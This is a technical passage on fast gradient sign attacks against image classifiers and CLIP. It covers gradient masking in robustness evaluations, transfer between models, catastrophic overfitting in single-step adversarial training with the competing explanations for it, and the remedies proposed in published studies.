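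Evaluations of CLIP defences now commonly include some of these checks. Naghavian and Tavassolipour ran 100-step PGD at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) used 100-step PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation by optimisation instead of taking a fixed number of sign steps.

### Masking in CLIP's own pipeline

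CLIP's low temperature can make gradients vanish even when the model has no defence. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct prompt's similarity is 0.18 higher than the wrong one's. At a temperature of 0.01, the wrong class has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which standard 16-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is proportional to that probability, so it is also zero. FGSM then returns the original image, which counts as having survived an attack.

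That gap is more than four times the one in the earlier dog-and-cat example, so the rounding should affect only the most confident predictions. Running the attack in 32-bit arithmetic prevents it in this case. Raising the temperature only for the attack also prevents it, but with more than two classes this can change FGSM's direction, so a careful tester would try several temperatures.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* proposes a defence that alters the image before classification. It adds random noise to each incoming image and measures how far the embedding moves. If the embedding moves by at least 20% of its length, the defence keeps the noisy image. Otherwise, it treats the image as a suspected attack and takes two gradient steps that push the embedding further from its starting point. Both the noise and the steps stay within 4/255.

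An attacker who computes gradients on CLIP alone ignores this procedure and therefore attacks a different system from the one in use. A stronger test would average the gradients over many random noise samples and account for the defence's steps. It would also need a way around the 20% threshold, because a yes-or-no decision provides no useful gradient. The paper acknowledges that attacks designed for a particular defence have broken earlier methods of this kind.

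The threshold also relies on attacked images being unusually stable under small noise, a pattern the paper reports for PGD examples. A single FGSM step might not push an image far enough into a stable region. An attacker could also aim for both a wrong answer and an unstable embedding. Testing only with standard attacks would not rule out either possibility, though neither shows that the defence fails.

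FGSM can also make systems that detect attacks look better than they are. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) attacked ordinary image classifiers and used CLIP to detect the altered images. Their simplest detector measures how close an image's embedding is to the region where the embeddings of strongly attacked images cluster. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing.

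| Attack | Detector's AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.9 |
| PGD | 89.2 |
| AutoAttack | 87.8 |
| Square Attack | 85.4 |
| Basic iterative method | 82.4 |
| DeepFool | 66.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 66.3 |

The first five attacks all had a budget of 8/255. FGSM was the easiest to detect, probably because it changes almost every pixel value by the full 8/255, while multi-step attacks change many values by less. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for perturbations with a small overall length, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others. Still, a developer who tested this detector only with FGSM would overestimate how well it detects other attacks.

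### Quick checks and debugging

FGSM is still useful for finding mistakes in an attack's setup before running a slower attack. If a step of 4/255 does no more damage to plain CLIP than random noise of the same size, the setup is probably wrong. The code may have skipped the budget conversion after normalisation, used the wrong labels or blocked gradients from reaching the image. A tester can find such errors in one pass over a few hundred images.

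Comparing FGSM's predicted gain in loss, ε‖g‖₁, with the actual gain checks the gradient calculation more precisely. At a tiny ε, the two should nearly agree. In the rippled example, a step of 0.01 has a predicted gain of 0.0200 and an actual gain of 0.01995. If they disagree at such a small step on a real model, the gradient calculation may contain an error, though rounding can also cause a mismatch. Pixel values need to stay as decimals for this check because rounding them to whole numbers from 0 to 255 would erase a tiny step.

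Repeating the comparison at larger steps shows how quickly the linear approximation becomes inaccurate. At a step of 0.1, the example's predicted gain in loss is 0.20 and the actual gain is 0.15. At a step of 1, the predicted gain is 2, but the loss falls by 1.16. A tester who sees this pattern on a real model knows that its FGSM score is unreliable and that stronger attacks are worth the extra time.

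FGSM can also save time as the first stage of a stronger test. Any image on which it fools the model counts as an error, so no other attack needs to try that image. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images. Running it first and then using a ten-step attack on only the remaining images would take about 6.1 gradients per image on average, instead of 10. The saving would be smaller on a robust model, because FGSM would fool it on fewer images.

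### Do single-step examples transfer better?

An older argument for FGSM concerns transfer between models. In their 2016 paper on training at scale, Kurakin and colleagues found that single-step examples transferred somewhat better than multi-step ones, and concluded that single-step methods were the best choice for black-box attacks.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues confirms the finding but not the conclusion. They generated perturbations on ResNet-50 at 16/255 and tested them on 12 other image classifiers, five of which had defences. The table gives average error rates in per cent, calculated from their results for each model.

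| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defended models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 28.9 |
| Ten plain steps | 99.6 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 24.6 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum and variance tuning | 99.6 | 65.0 | 46.7 | 40.8 |

FGSM transferred better than ten plain steps to all 12 models, although on two of the defended ones the difference was only three and six images out of 1,000. The usual explanation is that repeated steps exploit details specific to the source model. FGSM probably also benefited from making larger changes. Ten steps of 1.6/255 reach the limit of 16/255 only if they all go in the same direction. If one step goes the other way, the pixel value changes by only 12.8/255, whereas FGSM changes it by the full 16/255.

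Momentum removes most of that advantage. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack keeps a running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}$$

The momentum attack adds the gradient at each step to a running total of earlier gradients, then takes the sign of this total. The factor μ controls how much earlier gradients count, and dividing each new gradient by its ℓ1 norm stops one large gradient from dominating. Accumulating gradients makes successive steps agree more often. The momentum attack beat FGSM on 11 of the 12 targets. The exception was a defence that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each picture before classifying it. Against that defence, FGSM caused errors on 15.8% of images and the momentum attack on 13.3%.

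Variance tuning also corrects each gradient using gradients sampled near the image. This requires extra gradients at every step, but it beat FGSM on all 12 target models. GRA, another attack in the benchmark, did better still, with an average error rate of 65.4% across those models, compared with 28.7% for FGSM. An attacker who can compute more than one gradient therefore has little reason to choose FGSM for transfer attacks.

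These error rates include images that the target model would have misclassified without any attack. One adversarially trained model had an error rate of about 40% whether the attack used FGSM, ten plain steps or ten steps with momentum, so it would probably have made most of those errors anyway. The results also come from classifiers attacked with a budget four times the 4/255 often used for CLIP, so the differences may not be the same size for image-text models.

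Transferred examples can help a tester look for gradient masking. The tester computes perturbations on an undefended copy of CLIP and applies them to the defended version at the same budget. If they cause more errors than an attack using the defended model's own gradients, the defended model probably has weaknesses that those gradients don't reveal. FGSM can produce a first set of examples with little compute, but the momentum attack is better for a serious check, since a weak transfer attack could miss the same weaknesses.

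## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Adversarial training with FGSM sometimes works for several epochs and then fails, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. At first, the model learns to resist both single-step and multi-step attacks. Then, often within one epoch, multi-step attacks begin to succeed on almost every image, while FGSM succeeds less often than before. Developers can easily miss the failure because the model's accuracy on the FGSM examples used in training goes up.

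The experiments below all used image classifiers, not image-text models. They show how the collapse happens and suggest several explanations, but they can't show how likely it is when training CLIP or a model built on CLIP.

### A sudden collapse

Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting in 2020, while investigating why earlier attempts at FGSM training had produced fragile models. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for 30 epochs at a budget of 8/255, with plain FGSM steps from the unchanged image. The model classified 85.18% of unchanged test images correctly, but 0.00% under PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. Starting from a random point prevented the collapse, except when the step was 16/255, where accuracy under PGD was again 0.00%. A step that long moves every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range, wherever it starts.

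The plain FGSM model had been robust for a while. When the researchers stopped training before the collapse, it kept 38.86% accuracy under PGD.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a similar CIFAR-10 run epoch by epoch on test images. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had exceeded the loss under FGSM by at most 5%, so FGSM's perturbations had been almost as harmful as PGD's.

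Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a copy of the model every 100 batches. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In a repeat run with copies every 25 batches, the steep part of the fall took about 75 batches. Clean accuracy probably rose because the FGSM perturbations had become harmless, so the model was effectively training on ordinary images.

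A weak multi-step attack can also miss the collapse. Under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255, the model's measured accuracy rose to 86% even though PGD-10 was defeating it, which is an example of gradient masking. Wong and colleagues could detect the collapse in their runs with a five-step attack on a single training batch, but three steps were too few in Pan's runs.

The model doesn't lose robustness on every image at once. Pan attacked each saved copy of the model with PGD-10 on the same 1,000 validation images. Of the images on which the model was robust at the start, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images on which the correct class had only a small lead over the next one. A second, independently trained model lost robustness on the images in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48).

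Larger budgets make the collapse more likely. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 tests, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. With a random start, it worked up to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD fell to 0% at 10/255. PGD-2 and "free" training also collapsed, but at larger budgets than plain FGSM. The dataset also matters. Teymourian and colleagues found that plain FGSM training at 8/255 ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and 0.42% on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset.

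### Telling it apart from similar problems

Several other problems can look like catastrophic overfitting, but different tests reveal them.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Pace | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | The model does much better on training images than on new ones | Gradual | Unchanged images kept out of training |
| Robust overfitting | Robust accuracy on new images declines as training continues | Gradual | A strong attack on images kept out of training |
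| Catastrophic overfitting | Multi-step attacks succeed on nearly every image | Usually within an epoch | A multi-step attack, even on training images |
| Label leaking | The model works out the correct label from the perturbation | No sudden change needed | An attack that doesn't use the correct label |

In catastrophic overfitting, a model adapts too closely to the one attack used in training. Wong and colleagues observed that such a model fails under PGD even on its training images. It may still classify new, unchanged images well, whereas a model that overfits in the ordinary sense has learned details of its training images that don't carry over to new ones.

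Robust overfitting is a slow decline in robustness on test images that can happen without a collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a model with FGSM and an extra loss term that prevented catastrophic overfitting. The model's robustness on test images still fell slightly when training continued past 30 epochs, but it didn't collapse even after 200. They concluded that robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting need separate solutions.

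Lin (2025) argues in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* that in all three kinds of overfitting, the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly and so generalises worse. Even if that is right, developers need different tests for them. Comparing robust accuracy on training and test images can expose robust overfitting, but after catastrophic overfitting both figures may be close to zero.

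### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking when they trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with FGSM examples. The attack raised the model's accuracy from 76.6% on unchanged images to 88.7% on FGSM images at 8/255.

A single step alters the image in a simple, predictable way, and the model learned to infer the label from that alteration. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies the image made by a corresponding attack that didn't use it.

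The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with single steps towards the class the model considered least likely. Accuracy was then 77.3% on unchanged images and 73.4% on images perturbed at 8/255. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

Catastrophic overfitting, like label leaking, can raise accuracy under FGSM above clean accuracy, so this symptom alone doesn't show which problem a model has. Another of their experiments shows that fixing label leaking is not enough to make a model robust. A model trained on single steps towards the least likely class classified 74.5% of images correctly under the same attack at 8/255. Under the multi-step version of that attack, a model trained this way classified only 3.0% correctly, compared with 1.8% for a model without adversarial training. These results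 come from late in training, so they don't show whether the model had lost earlier robustness or never had much.

### Lost local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the collapse as a sudden loss of local linearity, the property that makes the FGSM step reliable. They measure it with gradient alignment, which compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

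$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

Here η is random noise that changes each pixel value by an amount drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. Gradient alignment is 1 if the two gradients always point in the same direction and about 0 if they are usually at right angles. In their CIFAR-10 run, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch in which the model collapsed. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell sharply at the same time.

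Gradient alignment is high early in training, which helps explain why FGSM works at first. In tests, a ResNet-18 started at 0.85. For a network with a single convolutional layer and random weights, alignment is provably at least 0.5 if the network has enough filters and the image has enough patches.

Even a network with one layer and four filters lost gradient alignment and collapsed when trained at a perturbation size of 10/255. During the collapse, one filter became a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

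The filter feeds into ReLU units, which affect the gradient only when their input is positive. On an original image, most of the units fed by this filter were off, but a little noise turned nearly half of them on. If 4 of 100 equally important units are on for the original image, and 49, including those 4, are on after adding noise, the cosine between the two gradients is 4/√(4 × 49), or about 0.29. A single filter can therefore make the gradient at the original image a poor guide to the gradient elsewhere within the perturbation budget. In deep networks, however, the researchers could not identify particular filters that caused the collapse.

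This explanation replaced an earlier one from Wong and colleagues, who had suggested that FGSM examples lack variety because a plain step changes each pixel value by exactly ε or not at all. A model might then resist those perturbations but remain vulnerable to smaller changes. In support, they found that PGD perturbations for a collapsed model contained intermediate values more often than those for a robust model.

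Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD-10 but pushing every pixel value of the final perturbation to its limit. The model reached 50.64% robust accuracy without training on intermediate values, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Intermediate values were therefore unnecessary, but training did require the right direction for each pixel value, which took more than one step to find.

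Lost linearity explains why FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations, but not why training makes the loss so curved in the first place.

### Abnormal examples

One possible reason is that FGSM begins to produce training examples that make the problem worse. These abnormal adversarial examples have a lower loss than the original image, L(x + δ) < L(x). As in the earlier curved-loss example, this can happen when a step passes over the peak and lands at a point with lower loss.

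Training on an abnormal example lowers the loss where the step landed, but may not lower the peak between the step's start and end. Lin argues that this further distorts the boundary between classes, so later steps produce even more abnormal examples. In Lin's test at 16/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed in the ninth epoch. The collapse was closely tied to the appearance of abnormal examples, and suppressing them could prevent it.

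This would also explain why accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy. If most steps lower the loss, the perturbed images are easier to classify than the clean ones.

Teymourian and colleagues found an example of such a distorted loss in a collapsed model trained at 8/255. They tested it with FGSM steps of other sizes, and also with steps in the opposite direction. Accuracy was high for a forward step of 6/255 but low for one of 2/255. For backward steps, it was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the model is robust to perturbations of certain sizes and fails on others. Sometimes a harmful perturbation lies along the FGSM direction, but the training step overshoots it.

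Kurakin and colleagues had noticed a related problem in 2016. When they trained with a fixed ε, their networks became robust only to that value, so they began choosing a random ε of up to 16/255 for each training image. Their models still failed against multi-step attacks, although training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images could have contributed to the failure.

The idea that variety matters can still be right if it covers the direction of the perturbations as well as their size. Teymourian and colleagues blame limited variety in either one. PGD training that pushed every pixel value to its limit had no intermediate values, but its later steps could still correct the direction, which a single step can't do.

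### Concentrated gradients

Mehouachi and Jabari focus on how the gradient is spread over the image. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full ε, even when a few values account for most of the gradient. They measure the spread with the squared ratio of gradient norms introduced earlier, which they call the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\varphi = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}}$$

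Here g is the gradient, d is the number of pixel values, and φ is the angle between the gradient and the FGSM perturbation. The ratio ranges from 1 to d, and equals d when all values contribute equally. For the earlier three-value gradient of (0.3, −0.1, 0.05), the ratio is about 2.0 and the cosine is 0.81. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and a ratio of 307, the cosine would be only 0.32.

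One hypothesis is that catastrophic overfitting occurs when gradients become concentrated in a few input values but the attack still changes every value by the maximum amount. In a CIFAR-10 test, the participation ratio, which measures how evenly the gradient is spread across those values, dropped sharply as the model collapsed.

Concentrated gradients can't cause the failure by themselves. A linear model may depend almost entirely on a few pixels, and so have a very low participation ratio, but FGSM still finds its worst perturbation exactly. The problem arises when the loss is also curved, because changing thousands of low-gradient values then adds little to the predicted gain in loss but moves the image much further from where FGSM computed the gradient. Concentrated gradients would therefore make lost linearity more harmful.

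Mehouachi and Jabari began by observing that training remained stable under the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall length of a perturbation, but collapsed under the max norm. However, they used an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 (about 0.125) and a max-norm budget of 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, an FGSM perturbation at that max-norm budget has an overall length of about 1.74, almost 14 times the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 training may have been stable only because its perturbations were so short.

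The same problem affects their tests of norms between these two. They found that single-step training could collapse when p, which sets the norm, was 32 or higher. Lower values prevented the collapse but reduced robustness somewhat. Lowering p spreads the perturbation less evenly and also makes it shorter. At p = 16, a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is at most 61% as long as the FGSM perturbation with the same ε. Separating the two effects would require comparing perturbations of equal length.

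### A learned trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour activated by a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might train a classifier to label any picture with a small yellow square as a cat. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that training with FGSM can accidentally create something similar. The model learns to identify the correct class from patterns in the perturbations, while still classifying unchanged images by their contents.

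They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and compared the perturbations for different classes. At epoch 5, when training was stable, the perturbations formed distinct groups by class. At epoch 20, after the collapse, the groups overlapped. They infer that the collapsed model processes perturbations through a separate internal pathway, which dominates the gradient.

To test for triggers, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a loss term that penalized similarity between new perturbations and that average. Training with a random start no longer collapsed. Final accuracy under PGD-10 was 33.99% instead of 0.00%, although it was only 14.76% under AutoAttack.

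They also tried methods for removing backdoors. One epoch of training on unchanged images could restore a collapsed model to stable adversarial training, but the collapse tended to return. Collapsed models also had some weights unusually far from their layer's average, and penalising these outliers helped prevent collapse.

The explanation resembles label leaking, since in both cases the model uses label information in the perturbation. It also fits the high accuracy under FGSM. But it is hard to reconcile with some of the evidence. If perturbations for different classes overlap after the collapse, they can't contain a strong pattern for each class. Zhao and colleagues respond that the triggers are weak and make up only a small part of each perturbation. In a separate comparison, however, perturbations within the same class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, while a simple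 shared trigger would suggest the opposite.

The added loss term may also affect the curvature, so preventing the collapse by discouraging class patterns doesn't prove that those patterns caused it. A more direct test would be to add the average pattern for one class to pictures of other classes. If the pattern works as a trigger, the collapsed model should predict the pattern's class more often than it does when random noise of the same size is added to those pictures.

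### Drifting weights

Pan looks for the cause in the weights instead of the perturbations. Along with copies of the model, Pan saved a running average of its weights in which each update counts for 0.05%. During the collapse, the model with the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10, while the current model lost most of its robustness.

Pan then examined the models on a straight line between the averaged weights, w̄, and the current weights, w:

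$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The test followed the lines between 12 pairs of averaged and current weights from before and after the collapse, with new FGSM perturbations at each point. On the lines from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% from the averaged weights to the current ones, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Because the loss hardly changed, minimizing it did little to move the weights back.

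The 7.5% figure may make the loss look flatter than it was. Pan trained with label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes some of the target probability and so keeps the loss above zero. With a smoothing of 0.4 spread evenly over ten classes, the lowest possible loss is about 1.4, and a model that gives every class the same probability has a loss of about 2.3. If the measurement included this smoothing, a 7.5% change would be between an eighth and a fifth of the gap between those two losses.

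A flat loss explains why the model doesn't recover, but not what moved the weights initially. Pan suggests that random variation between batches lets the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss. The mathematical argument that averaging cancels this drift assumes that nothing pushes the weights steadily in one direction. But Pan also reports that plain FGSM training, the method used in these measurements, does push them this way, which eventually shifts the average too. Reinforcement from abnormal examples could be one source of this push.

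The changes also seem to spread through much of the network. When Pan reset the parts that had changed most to their earlier values, accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. In the four-filter network, by contrast, removing one filter restored most of the lost alignment. A few unusual weights are therefore less likely to explain the whole failure in a deep network, although penalising them may still prevent it.

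### Which changes come first

If one of these changes causes the collapse, it should appear before the model loses its robustness. Measuring once per epoch is usually too infrequent to show which came first, because the whole collapse can take less than an epoch.

Teymourian and colleagues tracked several measures batch by batch during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Gradient alignment began to fall around batch 3775, and accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD around batch 3825. The share of abnormal examples changed later than gradient alignment. This suggests that the loss becomes curved first and that abnormal examples then make the curvature worse, though one training run can't show that this order holds in general.

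Their own warning measure, PertAlign, fell at the same time as gradient alignment. PertAlign is the cosine between the gradient the attack uses and the gradient at the attacked image. For small steps, the gap between this cosine and 1 grows with the square of the step size and depends on how much the curvature turns the gradient. The measure adds almost no computation because the second gradient comes from the same backward pass as the weight update, as in "free" training.

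Pan found an earlier sign by comparing the direction of the training attack with that of a PGD attack. The cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before robust accuracy collapsed. This sign gives more time to react, but each check requires running a PGD attack.

| Explanation | Measure | When it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lost linearity | Gradient alignment or PertAlign | About 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy separated |
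| Lost linearity | Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | Over the 200–300 batches before the collapse |
| Abnormal examples | Share of images whose loss falls after the step | Later than gradient alignment |
| Concentrated gradients | Participation ratio | Around the time of the collapse |
| Learned trigger | Overlap between the perturbations for different classes | Some time between epochs 5 and 20 |
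| Drifting weights | Training loss | Hardly at all |

Only the measures of lost linearity have clearly signaled collapse before it happens. The participation ratio might also do so if researchers measured it at every batch, but existing evidence mainly shows it changing along with the collapse. The trigger explanation describes differences between stable and collapsed models, and the weight measurements help explain why the training loss does not signal the collapse.

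Most of the explanations are compatible. The weights may move in a direction that hardly affects the training loss but makes the loss around each image more curved. FGSM steps then overshoot, especially if the gradients are concentrated, and training on the resulting abnormal examples increases the curvature further. A model in this state could also learn to recognise patterns in the perturbations. The main disagreement is over whether the weights drift in this direction at random or training pushes them. Researchers could test this by checking whether the weight updates before a collapse consistently point in the direction of the drift.

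Keeping gradients aligned, suppressing abnormal examples, lowering p, discouraging class patterns and penalising unusual weights have each prevented catastrophic overfitting in at least some tests. These results don't establish which change causes it, because if the changes reinforce one another, interrupting any of them might be enough to prevent it.

Researchers also can't yet use these explanations to predict reliably which training runs will fail. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not. Mehouachi and Jabari cite the opposite result for models trained normally on ImageNet and then adversarially for 15 epochs. Plain FGSM ended with 0.08% robust accuracy, while the version with a random start kept 16.49%. The different starting weights may explain the reversal, but it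 may also be due to chance, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat their ImageNet runs several times.

Small details can change which training runs collapse. When Pan added extra measurements during training, they altered the sequence of random numbers, and different runs collapsed than before.

Regular checks during training don't catch every failure either. Accuracy under FGSM and PGD differed by 15 points in healthy runs, so a gap of that size is not a reliable sign of failure. In one run with another single-step method, Pan found that accuracy on the validation images under PGD-10 was still 59.2% at the end of training, and the attack directions agreed well. But on the test images, accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.57% under AutoAttack.

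## Fixes for single-step training and what they achieve

Researchers have tried to prevent catastrophic overfitting by changing the attack step's starting point and length, the training loss, the shape of the perturbation, and the model's weights. The results below all come from image classifiers, not image-text models.

### Shorter steps and more noise

The simplest widely used remedy is the random-start step of Wong and colleagues, with η drawn uniformly from within the budget:

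$$\delta = \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\left(\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right)$$

With the recommended step size, α = 1.25ε, this fix works on CIFAR-10 only up to a budget of 9/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it already fails at 8/255.

Their explanation for the partial success is that a random start shortens the perturbation. Consider one pixel value whose gradient is positive. The start is equally likely to be anywhere from −ε to ε, and the step adds 1.25ε. Any start above −0.25ε overshoots the limit, so clipping leaves the value at exactly ε. This happens 62.5% of the time. The remaining starts end up evenly spread between 0.25ε and ε. The average squared change is therefore

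$$0.625\,\varepsilon^2 + \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\int_{0.25\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon} u^2\,du \approx 0.789\,\varepsilon^2$$

A negative gradient gives the same answer by symmetry. For any α between 0 and 2ε, the general formula is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_i^2\right] = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}$$

The square root of 0.789 is about 0.89, which gives the 89% figure mentioned earlier. At a budget of 8/255, that corresponds to a plain step of about 7.1/255. The calculation assumes that the gradient's sign doesn't depend on the starting point, which is reasonable while the loss is nearly linear.

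If length is what matters, a shorter plain step should work as well as a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on CIFAR-10, stopping each run before any collapse. Under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, accuracy was 36.35% with a plain step of 8/255, 45.35% with a plain step of 7/255, and 45.60% with the random start, so the randomness contributed almost nothing.

Shortening the step trains the model on weaker perturbations than it will face, which is a bigger problem at large budgets. At 16/255, random-start training with early stopping reached 22.24%, while PGD-10 training reached 30.65%.

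*Make Some Noise* (2022) takes nearly the opposite approach, with a method called N-FGSM. When the initial noise is large, clipping can remove much of the gradient step. N-FGSM treats the noise as data augmentation instead. It attacks the noisy image and doesn't clip the total change back to the budget:

$$\delta = \eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{U}(-k\varepsilon, k\varepsilon)$$

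With k = 2 and α = ε, N-FGSM can move a pixel value by up to 3ε, and its typical perturbation is √(4/3 + 1), or about 1.53, times as long as plain FGSM's. It can still remain stable where random-start training fails. When Mehouachi and Jabari trained WideResNet-28-10, a larger classifier, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 12/255, N-FGSM kept 30.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, while random-start training fell to 0%. Training can therefore avoid a collapse without short perturbations. Using many noisy copies of an image may also help keep the loss from changing sharply around it.

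The right amount of noise depends on the task. *Make Some Noise* reports that larger perturbation budgets need more noise. Some datasets remain difficult. Teymourian and colleagues found that N-FGSM reached only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST at 8/255. They searched for better settings of the existing methods but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

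### Adding terms to the loss

GradAlign, the gradient alignment method of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises the loss of local linearity directly:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

The bracket is 1 minus the gradient alignment for one image, and λ sets its weight. The weight was 0.2 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. Training stayed stable even at 32/255, but the model then classified only 23% of unchanged images correctly.

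GradAlign's penalty made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. PGD-2 needs only about 1.5 times as much computing as FGSM, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it did slightly better than GradAlign, with 48.43% accuracy under PGD attack compared with 47.58%. At 16/255, GradAlign reached 28.88%, while PGD-2 averaged 9.92% because some of its runs collapsed. PGD-10 did better than both, at 33.24%.

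Penalising the size of the gradient worked less well than penalising changes in its direction. At 16/255, the size penalty gave an average of 13.64%, with wide variation between runs. GradAlign does not help where FGSM is already stable. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 30.5% with GradAlign and 30.6% without it.

Consistency penalties take less computing. They discourage the model's class scores from changing much between the start and end of the attack step. If z(x) is the list of scores for C classes, x₀ is the starting point and x_adv is the attacked image, a common version is

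$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{adv}}, y) + \frac{\lambda}{C}\,\|z(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - z(x_0)\|_2^2$$

Several of the strongest single-step methods combine such a penalty with a different starting point. FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations found earlier in training, and LIET is designed to remove label information from the perturbation. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, both took about 1.3 times as long as plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for plain FGSM, probably because it stores past perturbations for the training images.

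NuAT puts the differences in scores for a whole batch into a matrix and penalises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. It worked very well on CIFAR-10, with 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, but reached only 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan traced a similar failure in a related method to the penalty's weight. That method's accuracy on CIFAR-100 collapsed to 11.2% with a weight of 4, but reached about 27% with a weight of 1.25 and a stronger consistency term.

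AAER penalises abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss is lower than that of the original image. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, adding this penalty to N-FGSM did not improve accuracy under AutoAttack, which was 47.38% with the penalty and 47.77% without it. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, the penalty raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 15.52% to 17.18%. The method still failed on PathMNIST, where accuracy was 1.89%.

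### Changing the shape of the perturbation

Mehouachi and Jabari's ℓp-FGSM lets pixel values with larger gradients move further. If g is the gradient, the change to value i is

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

When q = 1, the exponent is zero and the step is ordinary FGSM, while q = 2 makes the step proportional to the gradient. For the earlier gradient (0.3, −0.1, 0.05), setting q = 1.1 moves the corresponding input values by 97%, 87% and 81% of the budget.

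The method chooses q separately for each image. It aims to turn the step a small fraction, β, of the way from the FGSM direction towards the gradient. If these directions are 72° apart and β = 0.04, for example, the target angle is about 69°. An approximate formula gives the required q:

$$q = 1 + \frac{\tau\sqrt{d/\mathrm{PR}_1} - 1}{\Delta H}, \qquad \tau = \cos\left((1-\beta)\varphi\right)$$

Here d is the number of pixel values, PR₁ is the participation ratio and φ is the angle between the gradient and the FGSM perturbation. ΔH, the entropy gap, is another measure of how unevenly the gradient is spread. If ρᵢ is the share of ‖g‖₁ that comes from value i, then

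$$\Delta H = \sum_i \rho_i \log \rho_i - \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \log \rho_i$$

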